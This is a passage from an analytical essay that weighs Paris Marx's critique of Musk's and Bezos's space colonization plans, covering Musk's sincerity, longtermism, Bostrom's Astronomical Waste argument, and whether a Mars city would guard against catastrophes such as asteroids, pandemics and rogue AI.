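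SpaceX's FCC application described the satellites as a step toward "ensuring humanity's multiplanetary future among the stars", as quoted in The Space Review's *Musk's Moon mania*. This is a strong example of what Marx criticizes, a grand vision attached to a commercial project.

### Does Musk mean it?

Marx hasn't been consistent about what the Mars goal is for. In 2021 he called the colonization visions "nothing more than marketing ploys". In the 2024 episode he told Weinersmith that they often seemed more like PR than something Musk expected to achieve, though he added, "I'm sure there's a mix." After reading a biography of Musk, Weinersmith thought he was largely a true believer, and found that scarier than a grift.

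A few months later, in his newsletter Disconnect, Marx responded to a New York Times report that SpaceX had teams working on dome habitats, spacesuits and medical research for Mars. Unnamed sources had told the newspaper that the work was a "hype package". Marx again called the Mars ambitions "little more than PR and distraction", but he also complained that Musk was neglecting SpaceX's business to play in a "fantasy Martian sandbox". These views are hard to reconcile, because Musk wouldn't neglect SpaceX for Mars if Mars were only a way to sell SpaceX.

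Musk's pay package is weak evidence that he is sincere about Mars. He gets none of the billion bonus shares until a million people live there, however high the share price goes, but he loses nothing if that never happens. According to Fortune, he already owned about 5 billion shares, worth roughly $700 billion at the expected price. Because he can do without the bonus and controls the board that granted it, he gives up little by using it to advertise his commitment.

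In 2018, SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said the company couldn't go public until it was "flying regularly to Mars". It went public without having flown there. In early 2025, Musk used his position in the White House to push NASA toward Mars instead of the Moon, which Marx discussed with the space reporter Tim Fernholz in The Nation's *Elon Musk Is Remaking the US Space Program* (2025). This suggests that Musk cares about Mars, since NASA was already paying SpaceX for a Moon lander, although a Mars program would also have been good business for Starship.

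In December 2025 the White House made the Moon its priority, mentioning Mars only in passing, and two months later Musk announced his Moon city. He explained that ships can leave for the Moon every ten days, far more often than for Mars. As The Space Review points out, this was just as true when he was calling for Mars first. But since then the government had decided it wanted the Moon, and Musk had decided he wanted AI satellites, which he now plans to build in lunar factories and launch into space with a mass driver.

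Robert Zubrin, the best-known American advocate of settling Mars, called the switch "a huge mistake" and speculated that the reason for it was the money to be made from data centers on the Moon. He and Marx agree on very little else about space.

Musk most likely does want a city on Mars but changes course under pressure from customers, investors or politics. If so, the claim that Mars is only a ploy is wrong, but much of Marx's critique still holds, because a sincere dream can raise money and excuse a concentration of power just as well as a cynical one.

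### Is Mars a distraction?

Marx returned to the last step of his argument in his 2022 Time essay, *Elon Musk Is Convinced He's the Future*. He quotes the novelist Kim Stanley Robinson, whose Mars trilogy inspired some of the enthusiasm for settling the planet. Robinson calls Musk's plan a "1920s science-fiction cliché" and considers it a dangerous distraction from problems on Earth. Marx adds that SpaceX is sacrificing a south Texas town and a nearby wildlife reserve to Musk's ambition, and that astronomers worry about Starlink's effect on the night sky.

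Mark Whittington, who writes about space policy, replied in Washington Examiner's *Elon Musk's vision for the future is a positive one*. He made three main points:

- **People can do both.** Whittington calls the choice between exploring space and saving the planet a false one, and notes that politicians have been posing it since the debate over the space shuttle.
- **Space will pay for Earth.** He cites a Citigroup estimate that space mining will be a $100 billion-a-year business by 2040, and expects helium-3 from the Moon to fuel clean fusion reactors.
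- **Musk needs willing customers.** Governments and businesses choose to buy his launches, whereas Marx's future without private cars would require force.

The first point is a good one. Weinersmith, who dislikes Musk's plans, also told Marx that the trade-off is often false, because money cut from NASA's budget wouldn't necessarily go to solar panels. "Maybe just tax cuts?" Marx replied. On attention, Marx juxtaposes rocket launches with heat waves but has no evidence that people who follow the launches care less about the climate.

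The other two points are weaker. Weinersmith argues that mining the Moon wouldn't pay, and that only about ten asteroids are close and rich enough to be worth visiting soon. Customers who buy a launch or an internet connection haven't agreed to a city on Mars, even if Musk thanks them for funding one. Whittington also misreads the essay, which calls for better transit, cycling routes and railways but not for a ban on cars.

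Marx's 2021 article contains an answer on money that he didn't use against Weinersmith. It ends by calling for the public to seize billionaires' wealth and spend it on the climate. If a government did that, a dollar spent on Mars would be a dollar not spent on Earth. The trade-off therefore depends on how likely such a policy is, and in the United States it is currently unlikely.

The clearest case of Mars competing with something useful was the budget the Trump administration proposed in 2025, which Marx and Fernholz discussed. It would have cut NASA's science budget by 47 percent, according to the notes to *Elon Musk is Remaking the US Space Program w/ Tim Fernholz*, while offering new money for Mars technology. Congress rejected most of the cuts, and NASA's 2026 budget ended up close to the previous year's.

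## How does Marx connect space colonization to longtermism?

Marx thinks longtermism gives billionaires a moral excuse. If the far future matters most, a billionaire who accumulates money to reach space can claim to do more good than one who gives it to the poor. Marx is largely right about how Musk talks about his wealth. But longtermism didn't inspire Musk's or Bezos's plans, Bezos doesn't seem to use it at all, and in the best-known longtermist argument about space, safety matters more than speed.

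### Which claims are Marx's own?

In March 2021, after Senator Bernie Sanders criticized Musk's and Bezos's fortunes, Musk replied that he was accumulating resources to make life multiplanetary and "extend the light of consciousness to the stars". Marx's conversation with Manu Saadia on Tech Won't Save Us that year presented control as the real motive, and its notes link to Musk's explanation. Whether or not control is the motive, the reply is good evidence for Marx's later argument, because Musk answered a complaint about inequality by pointing to the far future.

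Marx discussed longtermism in May 2022 with Émile P. Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist who became a fierce critic of it. According to the notes to *The Dangerous Ideology of the Tech Elite* (Marx, 2022), longtermism helps billionaires "justify ignoring the crises facing humanity" while they accumulate wealth and pursue space colonization. The notes summarize the conversation, so it's unclear which of them made this claim.

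In *How Effective Accelerationism Divides Silicon Valley*, a December 2023 conversation with Torres, Marx called longtermism and related ideas "a real view from the top of the pyramid". He argued that people who have won at capitalism want an ideology that justifies their position so that nobody challenges it.

Torres made the more specific claims. They said Musk already wanted to colonize space, perhaps because of boyhood fantasies, and later noticed a philosophy that made this look like the most moral thing he could do. They also argued that longtermism makes present suffering seem almost insignificant. Lifting 1.3 billion people out of poverty would be very good, but a longtermist could consider it trivial compared with the value of an enormous future population.

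Marx made a similar charge in his four-part series *Elon Musk Unmasked* (2023). The series notes accuse Musk of spreading "harmful ideologies" to justify hoarding wealth for his projects. Marx has since applied the same objection to techno-utopianism outside space. In a newsletter quoted in Pixel Envy's *Sam Altman Does Not Care About You*, he argues that if OpenAI's chief executive were serious about adding ten years to people's lives, he would look at policies that could do it instead of "sci-fi fantasies".

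### Manifest Destiny and salvation

Marx also discussed an older source for the space plans with Mary-Jane Rubenstein, a professor of religion and science at Wesleyan University, in *The Dangerous Religion of the Corporate Space Race* (Marx, 2023). Rubenstein starts in the 1490s, when Pope Alexander VI gave the Americas to Spain. She continues through Manifest Destiny, the nineteenth-century belief that God had chosen white Americans to take the whole continent, to von Braun, who called space the last frontier.

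Rubenstein acknowledges that Musk and Bezos rarely mention God, but she thinks they keep the structure of a religious promise, in which disaster is coming and only those who follow the prophet will reach a better world. She also thinks they inherited the idea that land has no value except to people. Her example is Musk's suggestion of bombing Mars with nuclear weapons to warm it.

Marx said he "completely" agreed with Rubenstein that a story about saving the species helps sell projects that also make money. He added that the story makes it easier to play down the harm from Starlink and from SpaceX's site in Texas. He was especially worried that it works on policymakers. Rubenstein thinks, though, that Musk and Bezos believe what they say.

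A warning can sound religious and still be true. For example, an asteroid could end civilization even if the person warning about it sounds like a prophet. Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* makes a related reply to Torres, who groups longtermism with six other ideologies and compares them to a religion. It argues that atheists have long looked for hope in improving this world, and that this is "not especially sinister".

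A bigger problem with the colonial comparison is that the conquest of the Americas was wrong mainly because of what it did to the people who lived there, and nobody has found anything alive on Mars. Rubenstein answers that some people don't consider space empty. The Bawaka people of northern Australia believe that their dead live along the Milky Way, and they have objected to satellites that obscure it. This seems like a good reason to limit Starlink, but a weaker reason to oppose a distant city on Mars.

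Rubenstein's comparison works better for property. The Outer Space Treaty bars nations from claiming the Moon or any part of it, but a 2015 US law lets American citizens and companies own what they extract there. She argues that once one country treats space as something to own, the others have to follow or lose their share.

### What did Bostrom argue?

The longtermist case for settling space goes back to *Astronomical Waste* (2003), a paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who was then at Oxford. It has four main premises:

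1. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10¹³ stars.
2. An advanced civilization could use the energy of each star to run about 10⁴² computer operations per second.
3. Simulating a human mind takes about 10¹⁷ operations per second, and simulated people could have lives worth living.
4. It is a loss if good lives that could have existed never do.

The supercluster could therefore support 10¹³ × 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸ minds at a time. If each lives for a century, every century of delay means 10³⁸ fewer lives, or 10²⁹ per second to the nearest power of ten.

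Bostrom also gives an estimate for readers who doubt that computers could support conscious people. Assuming 10 billion biological humans around each star, he still puts the loss at about 100 trillion lives for every second of delay.

Bostrom concludes that whether humanity ever settles the galaxies matters far more than how soon it starts, because galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay people could realistically cause or prevent lasts for years or decades.

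Bostrom thinks a utilitarian, who wants to maximize total well-being, should accept a delay of more than 10 million years in colonizing space if it cuts the chance of an existential catastrophe by one percentage point. If the future could last a billion years, a delay of 10 million years would lose 1 percent of it, which is as much as the cut in risk would gain in expectation.

By the same arithmetic, waiting another century to settle Mars would lose one ten-millionth of the future. That would be worthwhile if it reduced existential risk by even a hundred-thousandth of a percentage point. Weinersmith's proposal to spend decades on research before sending many settlers fits Bostrom's argument much better than Musk's schedule does.

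This doesn't answer Torres's complaint about poverty, which is about what longtermists rank first rather than how fast they want to go. Bostrom does conclude that utilitarians should put reducing existential risk above everything else. People can avoid that conclusion by rejecting the fourth premise, since it's far from obvious that anyone is worse off for never having existed. But even someone who accepts all four premises would have to compare rockets with every other way of reducing risk, so the argument is a weak justification for spending a fortune on Mars in particular.

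### Did longtermism inspire Musk or Bezos?

Musk endorsed longtermism in an August 2022 tweet sharing *What We Owe the Future*, a book by the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill defending longtermism. He wrote, "Worth reading. This is a close match for my philosophy." Earlier that year, he had retweeted someone praising a paper by Bostrom, according to the notes to Marx's *The Dangerous Ideology of the Tech Elite*. Musk had also given money to Bostrom's institute at Oxford, as Torres wrote in *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (Current Affairs, 2021).

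But a "close match" suggests that Musk recognized a view he already held, and the dates support this. Bezos started Blue Origin in 2000. Musk founded SpaceX in 2002, the year Bostrom coined the term "existential risk" and a year before *Astronomical Waste* appeared. The word "longtermism" dates only from 2017, as Torres told Marx.

Musk gives a different origin. In July 2026, he wrote on X that Asimov's *Foundation* novels and the fall of Rome had convinced him to extend consciousness beyond Earth, to avoid "a potentially infinite dark age" (Basenor's *Musk on Mars* (2026)). In the novels, a galactic empire is about to collapse, and a well-prepared outpost can shorten the resulting dark age from 30,000 years to 1,000.

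In his 2022 *Time* essay, Marx described Musk's philosophy as "a technocratic longtermism inspired by Isaac Asimov's Foundation series". He used "longtermism" loosely, since the essay doesn't mention the philosophers Nick Bostrom or William MacAskill, but he was right to look to Asimov first.

A philosophy adopted late can still matter if it makes someone more certain or more persuasive. Asher Kessler of the London School of Economics considers longtermism an important ideological source for the leaders of Big Tech. Musk still argues in these terms. At Davos in January 2026, he said that humans might be the only intelligent life in the universe and presented his companies' work as a way to protect it (Rogelberg, 2026, *Elon Musk makes the case for why his $2.2 trillion tech empire*).

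Some of Musk's long-term reasons for colonizing space aren't urgent, though. Deccan Herald's *The Techno-Futuristic Philosophy Behind Elon Musk’s Mania* describes him telling a television host that people must leave Earth because the expanding sun will eventually incinerate it. He then assured the host that this was several hundred million years away.

The link to longtermism is much weaker for Bezos. Stranger's Guide's *Colonizing Mars* names *Star Trek* and the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov and Robert Heinlein as his influences, and Bezos himself credits O'Neill. He likes to think far ahead, and has paid for a clock in a Texas mountain that is meant to run for 10,000 years. But he argues for space habitats because of energy and growth rather than survival.

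Bezos comes closest to longtermism when he warns of "stasis", because longtermists count permanent stagnation as an existential risk. The future he describes, with a trillion people, also resembles Bostrom's, though Bostrom's lower estimate, 10²³ people, is a hundred billion times larger. The two men could support the same habitats for different reasons, so the resemblance doesn't show that Bezos took anything from Bostrom.

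### Would Mars protect humanity?

Someone who wants to reduce existential risk still has to ask whether a city on Mars is a good way to do it. Practical Ethics, an Oxford philosophy blog, argues that spending a few billion dollars to reduce the risk is rational, but leaves open whether Mars is the best choice. Musk's city would cost much more. Even at his target price of $200,000 a ticket, sending a million people would cost $200 billion.

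In July 2026, a critic on X suggested that Musk had overlooked that dangers on Earth could reach Mars. Musk replied that he had "always known" they could, but that the difficulty of the journey would reduce the danger. Basenor, a shop that sells Tesla accessories, illustrated his point with a pandemic, a rogue AI and a geopolitical collapse. That December, Kommersant's *Маск назвал угрозы, способные уничтожить человечество* (2026) reported an interview in which Musk named natural disasters, world war and uncontrolled AI as threats to humanity.

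Distance would help against some of these dangers much more than others:

- **Asteroids and supervolcanoes:** Mars would escape almost any natural disaster on Earth. The city would survive if it no longer needed deliveries.
- **Nuclear war:** Distance would probably help here too, unless the countries at war also had forces or rival settlements on Mars.
- **Pandemics:** The trip takes about six months, so most infections would show up before landing, and the city could refuse the next fleet. A disease that stays hidden for years could get through, as could one that somebody carried on purpose. Musk also wants to land up to 100,000 people at each alignment, which would give a disease many more chances.
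- **Rogue AI:** Distance would help very little. Software doesn't need a ship, and a radio signal reaches Mars in 3 to 22 minutes. Settlers would depend on computers for their air and water, so they might be even easier to harm than people on Earth.

Musk has heard the objection about AI before. Maureen Dowd reported in *Vanity Fair* in 2017 that he had described Mars to Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, as a place to escape from rogue AI. Hassabis answered that the AI would follow people there.

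Longtermists tend to worry most about AI and engineered pandemics. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in ten from AI, one in thirty from engineered pandemics, and one in 10,000 from all natural causes together. These are rough personal judgments, but if they are anywhere near right, a Mars colony would protect best against natural catastrophes, the least likely of the three.

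### Could refuges on Earth do as well?

The astrophysicist and journalist Adam Becker argues in Next Big Idea Club's *Um, No, We’re Not Colonizing Mars* that Earth would still be more habitable than Mars after an asteroid strike. A shelter on Earth would have gravity, water and air that people could filter, and its builders wouldn't have to launch anything.

Isolation on Earth can also protect people from disease. Several Pacific island nations kept Covid from spreading among their people for nearly two years by closing their borders. The longtermist Nick Beckstead argued in 2015 that even purpose-built refuges would make a decisive difference in only a few scenarios, partly because submarines, government bunkers and remote communities already exist.

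One advantage of a Mars city over a bunker is that people would live in it all the time. Residents would find out what breaks and learn to fix it, while the faults in an unused bunker could go unnoticed until people needed it. But people could also live permanently in a sealed town in Antarctica, for far less money. Mars is clearly better only against a disaster that reaches every shelter on Earth but not Mars.

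If Musk's main fear is a dark age, he may not need a city. In the same interview, he proposed storing perhaps all human knowledge on the Moon, on Mars and in deep space, according to InternetUA's *Ілон Маск хоче створити резервну копію знань людства на Місяці та Марсі* (2026). He didn't explain how survivors would retrieve it. Copies buried around the Earth would be easier to reach, and knowledge survived outside western Europe after Rome fell.

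The political scientist Daniel Deudney, whose book *Dark Skies* came up in Marx's conversation with Saadia, argues that expanding into space makes catastrophe more likely. Settlements might go to war with Earth, and technology that can steer an asteroid away from a planet can also steer one toward it. If Deudney is right, a consistent longtermist should oppose the plans that Marx thinks longtermism excuses.

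### Who is "we"?

In *We the Living*, Milan Ćirković (2026), an astronomer in Belgrade, defends space settlement against critics who dislike its advocates speaking for all of humanity. He complains that these critics stigmatize the word "we", and argues that humankind is a species and that people can reasonably discuss its future as one.

This answers well anyone who thinks the word itself is a trick. Extinction would kill rich and poor alike, so everyone has an interest in preventing it. But people can share a danger and still disagree about how to respond to it, who should pay and who should be in charge. Marx objects mainly to billionaires settling those questions themselves, and he could accept everything Ćirković argues about the species and still object.
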